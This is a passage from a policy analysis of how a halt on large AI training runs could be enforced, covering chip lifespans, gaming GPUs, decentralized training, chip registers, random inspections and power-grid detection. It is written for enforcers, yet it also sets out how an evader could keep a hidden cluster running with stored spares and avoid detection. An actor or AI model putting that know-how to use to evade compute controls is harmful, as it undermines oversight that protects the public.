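| 9% | 62% | 39% | 15% | 7 years |

The evidence favors an annual loss rate of 3% or 4% over 9%. Titan lost about 4% of its GPUs a year despite the corroding resistors, and the university cluster, if the claim about it is true, lost slightly less. The 9% figure is a count of interruptions, but it is still a reasonable pessimistic case because today's accelerators draw much more power than Titan's GPUs did and may wear out faster.

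Even in the pessimistic case, chip failures would do little to help enforce a strict limit on training. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s that lost 9% of its chips every year would have about 150 left after 20 years. Under the assumptions used earlier, those could pass 10^24 FLOP in 11 weeks.

The formula is weak because it assumes a constant failure rate. Hardware often fails early because of manufacturing defects, as on Delta, where most of the serious memory faults appeared during testing. Failures then become less frequent until parts start to wear out. On Titan, Min and colleagues found that failures clustered around 3.5 years of service. Memory errors also had a second peak, which may have had a separate cause.

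Reliability engineers often use the Weibull distribution instead, which allows the failure rate to change with age. Suppose one group of chips loses a steady 3% a year, while in another the failure rate starts near zero and rises in proportion to age. If both groups have 86% left after five years, an observer might not be able to tell them apart at that point. After 20 years, the steady group would have 54% left and the aging group only 9%. Nobody has the data to rule out the second pattern for the H100, since most accelerators in use are less than three years old.

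Epoch AI assumed much faster wear-out when it estimated Nvidia's installed computing power in early 2025. It modeled chip lifespans as a bell curve with a mean of five years and a standard deviation of 1.5 years. On that assumption, only a quarter of chips would last six years, and about one in 2,300 would last ten. If this is right, a ten-year halt would outlast nearly all of today's hardware.

The assumed lifespan is almost certainly too short. Epoch AI took the midpoint of two average times between failures, 2.9 years for Titan and about nine years for Meta's run. It notes that both are lower bounds on lifespan because the failures were not necessarily catastrophic. The Titan figure is also hard to reconcile with the later data. If each of Titan's 18,688 GPUs had failed every 2.9 years, there would have been about 39,000 failures in six years, nine times as many as Min and colleagues counted.

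Changing the assumed mean lifespan to three or nine years moved Epoch AI's total only between 3 and 4 × 10^21 FLOP per second, because most of the chips were new. After a halt on production, the stock would get older every year, and any forecast would depend mainly on the assumed lifespan.

Titan's corrosion problem also shows that chips do not fail independently. One bad component can affect every board of the same design, and a handful of Nvidia models account for most of the world's AI computing power. After ten years, nearly all the chips of some models might have failed while nearly all those of others still worked, so a government could not safely count on any particular model failing.

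### Repair, spares and storage

A determined owner could keep chips running longer than the average data center does. Titan's operators repaired its GPUs in three large rounds, two on the mechanical assembly and one on the circuit boards. Such repairs make commercial sense only while they cost less than a replacement. If nobody could buy a new accelerator, even difficult repairs would be worthwhile, and owners would strip broken servers for their working chips.

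Spares can keep a cluster at full strength for years. Cui and colleagues estimate that operators of larger systems would need 5–20% more GPUs than a job uses to cover failures. An evader would need more spares during a long halt. Suppose someone hid 2,000 chips, ran 1,000 and stored the rest. If 9% of the running chips failed each year, about 90 would need replacing annually, and the spares would last 11 years, assuming none failed in storage.

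Chips would probably fail less often in storage than in use. Heat and heavy work both raised the failure rate on the Titan supercomputer, and an unplugged chip in a cool room avoids both, along with the repeated heating and cooling that loosens contacts. Corrosion is the main exception because it can continue without power. A careful owner would seal the chips in dry, clean air and test a few occasionally. Stored chips also use no electricity and give off no heat, so they are harder to find than a running cluster.

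Drivers are a fairly weak limit on how long the chips remain usable. Manufacturers eventually stop updating them for old models, but a copy that works today will still work on the same server in 15 years, and a cluster with no internet connection has little need for security updates. Spare parts could be a bigger problem. A halt on AI chips need not cover ordinary processors, power supplies and fans, so owners of older eight-GPU servers could replace most of the parts around the accelerators. A rack of 72 Blackwell chips is harder to maintain because it depends on liquid cooling and specialized connections between the chips. A state could train technicians and make substitutes for many of these parts, but a small group with one hidden rack might lose the use of it after a single coolant leak, even if all 72 chips still worked.

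## Gaming GPUs and other consumer hardware

The world's gaming cards have a combined peak computing rate equal to that of perhaps 5 to 12 million H100s, compared with 46 to 50 million for the AI accelerators sold by December 2026. Hardly any of the gaming cards' computing power could go into a single training run, because the cards are spread across roughly 200 million computers, most have too little memory for a large model, and home internet connections are far too slow for ordinary training methods. Gathering thousands of cards in one building avoids most of these limits, so even the people who would exempt gamers want to stop bulk buying.

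### How many cards there are and how fast they run

A desktop gaming GPU comes on an add-in board, a removable circuit board with its own memory and fans. The market researcher Jon Peddie (2026), in *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter*, counted 12.5 million boards shipped in the second quarter of 2026. Peddie expects the market to shrink by 2.5% a year until 2030 and 193 million boards to be in use that year. The slow decline suggests that about 200 million are in use today, or four years of shipments at the current rate. The number of working boards is higher, because some people keep their old one after an upgrade.

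The best public evidence on which graphics cards people own is a monthly survey by Valve, which runs the Steam game store. No model dominates, and even the most common one in November, Nvidia's RTX 5070, was in only 3.68% of surveyed systems, according to TechPowerUp's *Steam Hardware Survey* (2026).

Nvidia rates the RTX 5070 at about 62 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic normally used for training. The older RTX 3060 performs about 26 trillion, and the high-end RTX 4090 and 5090 perform 165 and 210 trillion. An H100 performs 989 trillion, so matching one takes about 39 RTX 3060s, 16 RTX 5070s or six RTX 4090s.

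A card's memory size is a rough guide to its speed. The table combines the November share for each memory size, from HardverFokusz.hu's *Az RTX 5070 lett a legnépszerűbb videókártya* (2026), with an assumed speed based on Nvidia's ratings for typical cards.

| Memory | Share of Steam systems | Assumed H100e per card | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 GB | 2.3% | 0.12 | 0.003 |
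| 16 GB | 17.1% | 0.08 | 0.014 |
| 12 GB | 20.8% | 0.045 | 0.009 |
| 8 GB | 35.0% | 0.03 | 0.011 |
| Other, assumed to be mostly smaller | 24.8% | 0.01 | 0.002 |

The average card is equivalent to about 0.04 H100e, or 25 cards to one H100. It is assumed to be as fast as an RTX 3060 in the low case and an RTX 5070 in the high case.

| Case | H100e per card | Total for 200 million cards | Compared with 48 million H100e of accelerators |
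|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.026 | 5 million | 11% |
| Middle | 0.04 | 8 million | 17% |
| High | 0.062 | 12 million | 26% |

The survey data are not very reliable. In July 2026, PCGamesN's *16GB VRAM now Steam's most common spec* (2026) reported that 25.9% of systems had 16 GB and 25.3% had 8 GB. Gamers can't have swapped that many cards for smaller ones in four months. HotHardware suspected a quirk in the July survey, and GRYOnline.pl's *Zmiana warty na Steamie. GeForce RTX 5070 wyprzedził kultowego RTX 3060* suggests that Valve has since changed how it sorts memory. This hardly matters here, since the July shares would raise the average only from 0.039 to about 0.043.

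Other errors could be larger. The survey includes laptops, whose chips are usually slower than desktop cards with the same name. It also covers Steam users, who may own better cards than other people. The assumed speeds are Nvidia's, but TweakTown's *GeForce RTX 5070 is now the third most popular desktop gaming GPU* (2026) gives Nvidia 73% of Steam systems in July, AMD 19% and Intel 8%. The totals could also be too low, because Nvidia's gaming cards run twice as fast if they do all arithmetic in 16-bit precision, including the sums that training software normally keeps in 32-bit. Doing so would double the totals but can make training unstable.

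### Laptops, consoles and Apple computers

Add-in boards are a minority of the PC GPUs sold. Peddie (2026), in *PC GPU shipments increased 10.4% Q-Q, up 1.1% Y-Y*, counted 75.5 million PC GPUs of all kinds in the same quarter. Most of the others are small graphics units that are built into ordinary processors and are of little use for training. Gaming laptops are the exception. The laptop version of the RTX 4060, which has 8 GB of memory, was the second most common GPU on Steam in July.

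Sony and Microsoft have together sold well over a hundred million recent consoles. A PlayStation 5 has about 2% of an H100's 16-bit rate, so 100 million of them would in theory add about 2 million H100e. But consoles run only software that the manufacturer has approved, so they are the least worrying consumer hardware for enforcing a halt.

Apple's computers can have much more memory than a gaming card, but they do arithmetic more slowly. Their processor and GPU share one pool of memory, and Apple has sold desktops with as much as 512 GB, enough to hold some very large models. Their arithmetic is also slow compared with a data center chip's, so they are much better suited to running a finished model than to training one.

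### Why little of this power is usable for training

Memory is the first constraint that rules out most gaming cards. A common training setup needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the chip has to store the parameter, the latest correction to it, and running averages of earlier corrections. An 8 GB card can therefore train a model of at most 500 million parameters, and a 24 GB card one of at most 1.5 billion. These limits leave no room for the data, so the practical maximums are lower.

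A standard approximation links a model's size to its training compute:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Developers who want the best model for a given amount of compute train it on roughly 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter. At that ratio, a run of 10^24 FLOP, the point at which Scher and colleagues' draft agreement prohibits training, would produce a model of about 90 billion parameters. One working copy would take up about 1.5 terabytes of memory and so need more than 60 cards with 24 GB each, or more than 180 with 8 GB. A developer could use the same compute to train a smaller model on more data, with some loss of quality.

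Only about 2.3% of Steam systems have a card with 24 GB of graphics memory. If the same share holds across 200 million cards, 4.6 million of them have 24 GB, with the combined computing power of roughly 600,000 H100s. That is close to the median estimate for all the accelerators smuggled into China. The count excludes the RTX 5090, which has 32 GB.

The slow links between homes are a bigger obstacle. In normal training, the chips share their adjustments to the model several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*. Data centers have special networks for this. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts the upload speed of a typical home connection at about 60 megabits per second. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, so a single exchange of adjustments at that speed would take about eight days.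 Training it took about 235,000 exchanges, so the full run would take about 5,000 years.

Gaming cards also belong to millions of people who switch them off or want to play games on them. The cards use more electricity than AI chips do for the same computation. An RTX 4090 can draw 450 watts, so the six needed to match an H100 can draw 2,700 watts, compared with 700 for the H100. An ordinary American household circuit supplies at most 1,800 watts.

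### How training over the internet works

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a workshop paper on AI governance, distinguishes two developments that people often confuse. Large companies are linking their own data centers so that one training run can use several sites. Separately, communities of volunteers and small firms are trying to train models over the ordinary internet without central control, and only this approach could use gaming GPUs.

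The main trick is to communicate less often. Each participant trains its own copy of the shared model on different data for many steps, then reports how its copy has changed. The system averages these changes and applies them to the shared model, and the next round begins. Researchers at Google DeepMind tested this method, called DiLoCo, in 2023. Epoch AI reports that they could leave up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss in performance, which cuts traffic by a factor of 500.

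Participants can also send less data each time by rounding the numbers off, or by sending only the largest changes and saving the rest for a later round. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that did both and shrank each message more than 146-fold.

These methods still need every participant to hold a full copy of the model, which a gaming card can't do if the model is large. The alternative is to divide the model's layers among participants and pass intermediate results from one to the next. This gets easier in one respect as models grow, because the cards spend a smaller share of their time waiting for data. Doubling the width of the layers doubles the size of the messages between participants but quadruples the calculation each participant does.

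All of this reduces performance somewhat. Epoch AI cites an experiment in which going from one participant to eight had the same effect as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If that trend continued to 10,000 participants, which is a long extrapolation from eight, training over the internet would need about six times as much compute as training in a data center to get the same result. If the extrapolation holds, the extra compute would be expensive but not prohibitive for someone with no other way to train.

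### What public projects have trained

Volunteers had trained a model on consumer hardware by 2021. The run took 22 days, according to *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026), and would have taken over three months on a server with eight V100s. It was still a tiny run, because eight V100s together have about the same peak computing speed as one H100.

Later projects are much larger, but most of the growth came from data center chips.

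| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | Up to 112 H100s at 14 nodes |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | about 5 × 10^23 FLOP | At least eight B200s per participant |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3 × 10^22 FLOP | Mostly high-end gaming and workstation cards |

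The Covenant-72B figure follows from the formula above. It is about half the draft agreement's prohibited level, and all three runs are above the 10^22 FLOP at which the draft requires approval. The model also performed respectably on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. It scored 67.1%, slightly above the 65.6% of Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, a 2023 model trained in a data center on nearly twice as much text. Other internet runs have gone worse. Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model from the company Nous Research, scored 24.2% after training on 1.2 trillion tokens, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing.

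Covenant-72B shows that slow connections don't prevent a large training run, but it provides very little evidence about gaming cards. Anyone with eight B200s, Nvidia's best data center chips, could join without permission. Eight B200s amount to about 20 H100e, so the draft agreement would already require every participant's hardware to be in a declared facility.

The strongest evidence about consumer cards comes from the language model Pluralis-8B. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) describe how their company, Pluralis Research, trained it over 40 days in May and June 2026. They split the model into seven stages, and 330 outside machines contributed at some point, with about 60 connected at a time. The run kept going even though machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. For each unit of computing power, it processed 63% as much text as a comparable run on a cluster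 of H100s.

The contributors' machines were much more powerful than an average gaming PC, though. Only 55% used an RTX 4090 or 5090. The rest had workstation cards or the L40S, a data center chip, and by late June the L40S was the most common model. Every machine needed at least 24 GB of graphics memory and 80 GB of ordinary memory. HardverFokusz.hu reports that 79% of Steam users have either 16 or 32 GB of ordinary memory, so at least that share would fail the second requirement. The median contributor had 504 GB, which suggests that many of the machines were servers.

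Pluralis also supplied much of the computing power itself. At the run's peak, the cards had a combined rated speed of 39,749 trillion operations per second, or about 40 H100e. The first and last stages ran entirely on the company's machines and accounted for 30% of that total. Pluralis ran four more machines at each of the five middle stages. If those were as fast as its others, the company provided over half of the total, and the 60 or so outside machines supplied only about 18 H100e. At the pace of this run, the whole network would have needed about three and a half years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

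The system received requests to take part from 612 internet addresses and admitted 208, because it could not handle them all. Even 612 is small compared with the millions of people who own suitable cards.

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs over the internet grew 600,000-fold between 2020 and 2025, or about 20-fold a year, while the compute used for frontier models grew about fivefold a year. At the end of 2025, frontier models still used about 1,000 times as much compute as the largest internet runs. That gap would close in five and a half years if both trends continued, but Epoch AI doubts that they will. Covenant-72B used about eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, which finished some 16 months earlier, so growth in the largest internet runs already looks slower than the trend.

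### How much consumer hardware people have pooled

The projects that have pooled the most gaming hardware did work other than AI training. Folding@home, which simulates how proteins move, grew enormously in early 2020, when volunteers joined to study the COVID-19 virus. Epoch AI puts its peak at 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP per second, more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined at the time. A hundred days at that rate would total about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly the compute used to train GPT-4 and 20 times the draft agreement's limit.

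Ethereum mining drew in far more cards because it paid. Until September 2022, the cryptocurrency rewarded computer owners for making huge numbers of guesses at a numerical puzzle, which gaming cards did well. At its peak that year, the network made about 10^15 guesses per second. A typical mining card made 30 to 100 million per second, so matching the network would have taken 10 to 30 million cards, though specialized mining machines did some of the work. The cards were slow at AI arithmetic by today's standards, and together they amounted to perhaps 200,000 to 600,000 H100e.

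Both examples greatly overstate how much hardware a training run could use. A machine that folds proteins or mines cryptocurrency can work alone on its piece of the problem and send back a short answer, so a slow connection is enough, but training has to combine the work of all the machines again and again. Epoch AI also compares internet training with Bitcoin, whose mining equipment it values at about $30 billion. That equipment consists of specialized chips that can't train a model, so the comparison only indicates how much money a decentralized network can attract.

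The cryptocurrency and protein-folding networks were also public, as a project that recruits thousands of strangers almost has to be. Pluralis ran an open dashboard, and a single program on its own servers decided which machines could join. Under a halt, a government could order such an organization to stop. Epoch AI, however, concludes that training over the internet limits what regulation can achieve if enforcers assume that training happens in large data centers.

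### Whether to exempt consumer cards

Aarne and Petrie (2025) make the most developed case for exempting gaming cards in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*. They propose adding to AI chips a tamper-resistant processor that could prove how an owner had used the chips, or enforce rules on their use. They would probably exempt gaming cards, provided that governments made reasonable efforts to limit the cards' usefulness in large clusters and prevent stockpiling. Distributors might have to show that a random sample of their cards had gone to ordinary consumers.

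Aarne and Petrie expect states and large companies to avoid gaming cards because inspectors and intelligence agencies would notice any large-scale use. They also argue that there are too few cards for a major stockpile, and that a buyer who took a large share of the supply would be conspicuous. They think it is "unlikely to ever be feasible" to train very powerful models on home computers linked over the internet. Recalling cards already sold would probably be impractical, and restricting new cards would do little to stop malicious users if the old ones stay in circulation.

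This argument is persuasive for the system Aarne and Petrie have in mind, but much less so for a halt. They define a very powerful model relative to the best models of its time, and they want to govern AI as it advances rather than hold it to a fixed limit. Under their plan, well-equipped developers keep advancing and can use their better models to defend against what someone trains on leftover cards. Under a halt, nobody is supposed to advance, and the limit stays fixed.

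Matching 1,000 H100s takes about 6,000 RTX 4090s. That is 0.05% of the boards that manufacturers ship in a quarter, too few to notice in sales totals. To find such a stockpile, inspectors would need records of individual bulk sales and of buildings' electricity use, since 6,000 cards running in one building would draw 2.7 megawatts.

*Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, an analysis by Erich Grunewald for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), modeled Chinese organizations trying to collect as many high-end gaming cards as possible by 2035. Its scenarios covered collection with legal imports, with massive investment, and under stricter enforcement. It estimated that a well-funded effort could gather hundreds of thousands of cards, or even millions, and that better enforcement would cut the number to about a third.

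High-end gaming cards cost less than a tenth as much as data center GPUs and offer three to six times as much theoretical performance per dollar. But they are awkward to use at scale because their shape doesn't suit server racks, Nvidia's driver license prohibits using them in data centers, and the manufacturer may refuse support. Grunewald judges these problems manageable with enough engineering, and Chinese workshops have already refitted gaming cards with more memory or a different shape for AI work. He estimates that a data center GPU would still train large models about three times as fast as a gaming card in 2025, and about five times as fast in 2035.

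Grunewald, writing before OpenAI released GPT-5, concluded that such a stockpile would fall short of the frontier but could quickly reproduce GPT-4. That result is tolerable for export controls, which aim to keep China behind, but reproducing GPT-4 would take twenty times the compute allowed under a halt at 10^24 FLOP.

The analysis recommends keeping the legal distinction between gaming and data center chips for now, because chip designers can work around most technical definitions. The US government should watch where gaming cards go, require exporters to check their customers, and refuse licenses for any future gaming card well suited to large AI workloads. Manufacturers could make the two kinds of chip more distinct. Nvidia has already limited the AI performance of some gaming cards, partly to protect sales of its more expensive products.

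Governments that exempt existing cards from a halt would also have to decide what to do about new ones. If factories went on making 50 million cards a year, and the average card were as fast as an RTX 5070, they would add about 3 million H100e annually. Aarne and Petrie mention a cheap way to make new cards less useful for AI, which is to put a small tax on cards that can run any software or that have fast networking. The tax would push manufacturers toward locked-down designs like those in consoles. It would not affect the 200 million cards that people already have.

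Scher and colleagues' rule for clusters is a simple way to leave gamers alone without exempting bulk owners. Its threshold of 16 H100e equals about 96 RTX 4090s or 260 RTX 5070s, far more than a household would own. A large gaming café or an animation studio might reach it, and would do so with fewer cards if the rule also counted memory, because gaming cards have more memory relative to their speed than an H100 does.

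That threshold protects gamers only while training a dangerous model takes a lot of compute. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. With the settings used earlier for the H100, a single RTX 4090 would need about 190 years to perform 10^24 operations. If the trend continued for five years, the same card could train an equally capable model in less than a year, assuming the model also shrank enough to fit in its memory. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers at that point and consider it "certainly not morally desirable" to try. This is one of their main reasons for restricting research on better algorithms, though they admit such restrictions are normally a bad idea.

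## Finding and registering existing chips

Governments could probably register most of the world's AI accelerators within weeks, because a few very large owners hold most of them and can be identified from manufacturers' sales records. The rest would be much harder to find, because small clusters leave fewer traces. Even a state that had found every chip on its territory would still have to convince its rivals that it had.

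### How a chip census would work

A chip census is a one-time count of existing chips and their holders. Scher and colleagues would start with the last few years of sales records from chip companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei. They would also collect records from server builders such as Dell, Supermicro and Lenovo, because a chip company that sells to them may not know who bought the finished servers.

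Owners would have to declare their chips, and the authorities could then match the declarations against sales records. Suppose Nvidia's records show 10,000 chips going to a server builder, which sold 8,000 of them to a cloud company and 2,000 to a distributor. If the cloud company declares 8,000 chips with the right serial numbers, investigators can move on to asking the distributor about the other 2,000. A declared chip with no sales record may also lead investigators to a smuggling route.

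Inspectors would then visit the declared sites, count the chips and compare a random sample of serial numbers with the declaration. They would need to check serial numbers because a site could hold the declared number of chips even if some were not the ones declared.

Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI has used public data to trace 78% of the world's stock of AI chips to a named company, without any legal power to demand records. They think much of the remainder is traceable too, which would leave roughly a million chips with no known owner. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rate a register of owners and locations as highly feasible and expect it to take less than a year to develop. They warn that starting the register could be quite difficult, because millions of chips are already in use and they knew of no central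 system for tracking them.

Scher and Thiergart would track chips rather than search for data centers. The world has tens of thousands of data centers, and probably only a small fraction contain AI chips. Better methods of distributed training could also let several small sites work as one large one, so an inspector who judged each building separately might miss a prohibited run. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) expects a chip register to be especially effective against distributed training. Such a run needs more chips in total, and a larger number is harder to obtain without leaving a record.

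Aarne and Petrie also expect a census to reach very high coverage fairly easily, because ownership is highly concentrated and export controls already require owners to keep records. But they think perfect coverage would be very difficult, partly because a government could pressure its companies to falsify their books. Aarne and Petrie hope to reduce unregistered chips to a marginal source of computing power, comparable to others such as gaming cards.

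That standard is too loose for a halt. An unregistered cluster of accelerators is far better suited to a large training run than scattered gaming cards. A census that covered 99.9% of today's stock would still miss the equivalent of about 48,000 H100s.

### What the register would contain

Scher and colleagues' draft agreement requires each country's register to list the location, type and number of chips in every cluster above 16 H100e, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. Inspectors can tell from a chip's type how fast it computes, and the connections help them judge which chips could work together on one training run. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025) propose also recording each chip's past owners, its declared use, and every transfer between organizations or across borders. If a chip went missing, investigators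 would then know who had it last.

A register like this goes out of date whenever someone sells or moves a chip. Under the draft, governments would update it at least every 90 days. They would also give 14 days' notice of any planned transfer, which the agreement's technical body would have to approve first. Repairs need an entry too, because a technician may replace a faulty board with one that has a different serial number.

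Scrapping needs the closest supervision. The draft treats a broken chip as a working one until inspectors have certified its destruction, which is sensible because many faulty chips can be repaired and the numbers are large. If owners lose 3% or 4% of today's stock each year, they will report annual losses of 1.4 to 2 million H100e. If inspectors accepted those reports without checking and 1% were false, at least 14,000 H100e would drop out of the register every year.

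The proposals differ on small holdings. Scher and colleagues don't require owners to register loose chips below the 16 H100e limit, though governments would make reasonable efforts to notice anyone collecting them. They expect few such chips to be unaccounted for once the clusters are registered. Aarne and Petrie would set the threshold for registering data center chips comparatively low, because a register is cheap to run and would make it much easier to extend controls later if small clusters turned out to be more dangerous than expected. Their argument is stronger, at least for accelerators, because the authorities would have to process the sales records anyway, and a loose chip is easier to trace soon after its sale than ten years later.

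### Where the trail breaks

Sales records are most reliable for a chip's first buyer. A reseller may keep poor records, or record a sale as "eight servers" without listing the serial numbers of the 64 chips inside. If the chips are resold several times, investigators need usable records from every seller, and one gap can be enough to make them lose track of the chips.

When a shell company buys chips, the sales record may be complete and accurate, but the named buyer has no staff or premises, so investigators have to use bank records to find out who controls it. Bankruptcies also scatter chips, even when everyone is honest. A liquidator has to sell a failed company's servers quickly, often in mixed lots, and the employees who knew what was in each rack may have left.

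Smuggled chips are the hardest to find and register. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips entered China illegally in 2024 and 2025. Barnett points out that such chips may lack formal records. The manufacturer's sales records still identify the last legal buyer, whom police can question.

Scher and colleagues suggest several ways to find chips that investigators have lost track of. Police could pose as buyers or sellers of unregistered chips, and investigators could interview the technicians who install servers and cooling equipment. Scher and colleagues also suggest monitoring repair shops, which is a good idea for a long halt because the owner of an unregistered cluster will eventually need repairs.

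### The timetable

Scher and colleagues would start with the largest clusters, which can break the rules fastest and are easiest to find. The table compares their deadline for each size range with the time the smallest cluster in that range would need to reach the draft's prohibited level of 10^24 FLOP.

| Cluster size | Deadline for registration | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10,000 H100e | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
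| Above 1,000 H100e | Day 10 | 12 days |
| Above 100 H100e | Day 100 | 117 days |
| Above 16 H100e | Year 2 | 2 years |

The deadlines would put the smallest clusters in each range on the register at about the time they could finish a prohibited run. Clusters near the top of a range could finish much sooner. One with 9,000 H100e could reach the limit in 1.3 days, more than a week before its deadline. The draft partly covers this gap by requiring every owner of a cluster above 16 H100e to report it on day 1, but this only works for owners who comply.

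Acting on Day 1 of the agreement is realistic only if governments prepare well in advance. Scher and colleagues expect governments to be monitoring the locations of clusters above 1,000 H100e before the agreement takes effect. On Day 1, domestic and international staff would go to the major data centers to make sure nobody removed chips.

The draft is inconsistent about the last deadline. Its legal text gives governments 120 days to locate every cluster above 16 H100e and move it into a declared facility, but the timetable in its appendix allows two years. Four months may be enough when owners cooperate, but finding the other clusters would more plausibly take two years. Negotiators would have to choose one deadline, because many governments could violate the 120-day rule just by being slow.

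A few large sites hold so much of the stock that most chips would be registered long before most clusters. Scher and colleagues consider sites with 100,000 chips easy to find and those with 10,000 probably fairly easy. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips, and think those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

### Which tools work at which size

Scher and colleagues rate how useful each tool would be to a government searching its own territory:

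| Tool | 10,000 H100e and above | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory reporting | Very | Very | Very | Very |
| Sales and supply records | Very | Very | Somewhat | Somewhat |
| Inspections | Very | Very | Very | Somewhat |
| Interviews and informants | Very | Very | Very | Somewhat |
| Satellites and aircraft | Very | Somewhat | – | – |
| Electricity monitoring | Somewhat | – | – | – |
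| Monitoring the black market | – | Somewhat | Very | Very |
| Sting operations | – | – | Very | Very |
| Compensation for owners | – | Somewhat | Very | Very |
| Location-reporting firmware | – | – | Somewhat | Somewhat |
| Whistleblower programs | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat |

These ratings are four researchers' judgment, not test results. They suggest that finding the smallest clusters would depend mainly on owners coming forward and on catching people who trade chips. An owner who bought 20 chips years ago, tells nobody and never sells them would be hard to find with any tool in the table.

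Some evidence supports the satellite ratings. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a program by the researcher Joshua Clymer that identifies data centers in satellite images. It detected every data center in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100e, and missed all four that used less. Four sites are too few to establish a firm limit, and intelligence agencies may do better. Smaller data centers are also much more numerous. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, few enough for analysts to examine one by one, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

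### How random inspections work

Inspectors can't check every chip, but they can make large violations very likely to come to light by choosing what to check at random. The standard formula is:

chance of finding at least one violation = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Here p is the chance that inspectors check any particular item, and n is the number of items that break the rules. Aarne and Petrie use the formula for factory tests of new chips. If testers examine one chip in every 1,000 and a saboteur has altered 1,000 of them, each altered chip has a 99.9% chance of escaping the test. The chance that all 1,000 escape is 0.999^1000, or 37%, so the testers have a 63% chance of catching at least one.

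The same calculation works for a register. Suppose a data center has declared 100,000 chips and 1,000 of them are missing. An inspector who looks for 300 randomly chosen serial numbers has a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If only 100 chips are missing, the same check has a 26% chance of success, and the inspector would have to look for about 3,000 serial numbers for a 95% chance. Catching small violations by sampling therefore requires many checks, which is a problem for an agreement that sets its limit at 16 H100e.

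Inspections also have to be unpredictable. Rehman (2026), a self-described non-expert, argues in the forum post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" audits could give owners time to remove evidence, and that visits should be random or at very short notice, as in nuclear inspections. This is right, since the formula assumes that nobody knows in advance which items the inspectors will check.

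How high the chance of detection needs to be depends on what a violator hopes to gain. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, uses a standard result from the theory of inspections, which predicts that a rational actor will cheat only if:

chance of being caught < gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

If a company values a prohibited model nine times as much as it fears the penalty, inspectors need at least a 90% chance of catching it to deter it. A group that believed the model would bring it enormous power might accept even worse odds. Raising the target chance of detection from 95% to 99% takes only about 1.4 times as many inspections, so a government could reasonably choose the higher target.

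### Finding chips through electricity data

Checking serial numbers can expose missing chips at a declared site, but it can't find undeclared sites. Parshall's November 2026 paper examines whether American electricity data could reveal them. Its estimates start from 16 H100s, the smallest cluster that matters under the draft agreement.

A server's ordinary processors, memory and fans also use power, so Parshall estimates a draw of about 1 kilowatt per H100, or 16 kilowatts for the cluster. Cooling adds roughly 60%, for a total of about 26 kilowatts. An average American household uses about 1.2 kilowatts, so the cluster uses as much electricity as about 20 households. Parshall concludes that a site like this could not plausibly run on a residential meter.

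That leaves around 21 million commercial and industrial meters. Only about 943,000 of the country's 5.9 million commercial buildings use more than 25 kilowatts on average, and most of those use far less at night than during the day. A training cluster runs around the clock, so its power use is steadier. The usual measure of steadiness is the load factor, which is a building's average use divided by its peak. A typical business has a load factor of about 0.5. In a sample of 796 buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts, only six had a typical monthly load factor above 0.9. An undeclared cluster with its own meter would stand out, and inspectors could visit the few ordinary buildings with the same pattern.

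Utilities already do similar work to find stolen electricity and indoor cannabis farms. Sacramento's utility gave police lists of customers who averaged more than 3.8 kilowatts, about a seventh of what the 16-chip cluster would use. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s, at up to 4,000 sites that Parshall estimates drew 20 to 40 kilowatts each. The utility compared the power entering each part of its network with the power recorded by customers' meters, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%. This is good evidence that utilities can find loads the size of the 16-chip cluster, though the British Columbia campaign did not find all of them.

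Electricity data alone can't rule out every site. For the smallest clusters, Parshall estimates that about 235,000 American sites would remain candidates and calculates how many randomly chosen sites inspectors would have to visit. The table assumes that a prohibited run uses many 16-chip clusters and inspectors want a 95% chance of finding at least one within two years.

| Size of the training run | Clusters needed | Inspections per year |
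|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 13 | about 24,000 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 131 | about 2,600 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 1,313 | about 270 |

Larger runs are easier to catch because they need more sites, and finding any one site exposes the run. With the mix of cluster sizes that is hardest for inspectors, the numbers rise to about 40,000, 6,700 and 800. The US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, carries out about 30,000 inspections a year, so an agency of ordinary size could handle many of Parshall's scenarios.

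Inspections would be much less effective at enforcing the strictest proposed limit, 10^24 FLOP. A run of that size would need only one or two of these clusters for two years. By the same method, inspectors would have to visit roughly 90,000 to 110,000 sites a year to have a 95% chance of finding one. That is three or four times as many sites as OSHA visits. Parshall's figures also assume that inspectors always recognize the chips when they visit the right site. If they failed half the time, they would need about twice as many visits to catch the larger runs.

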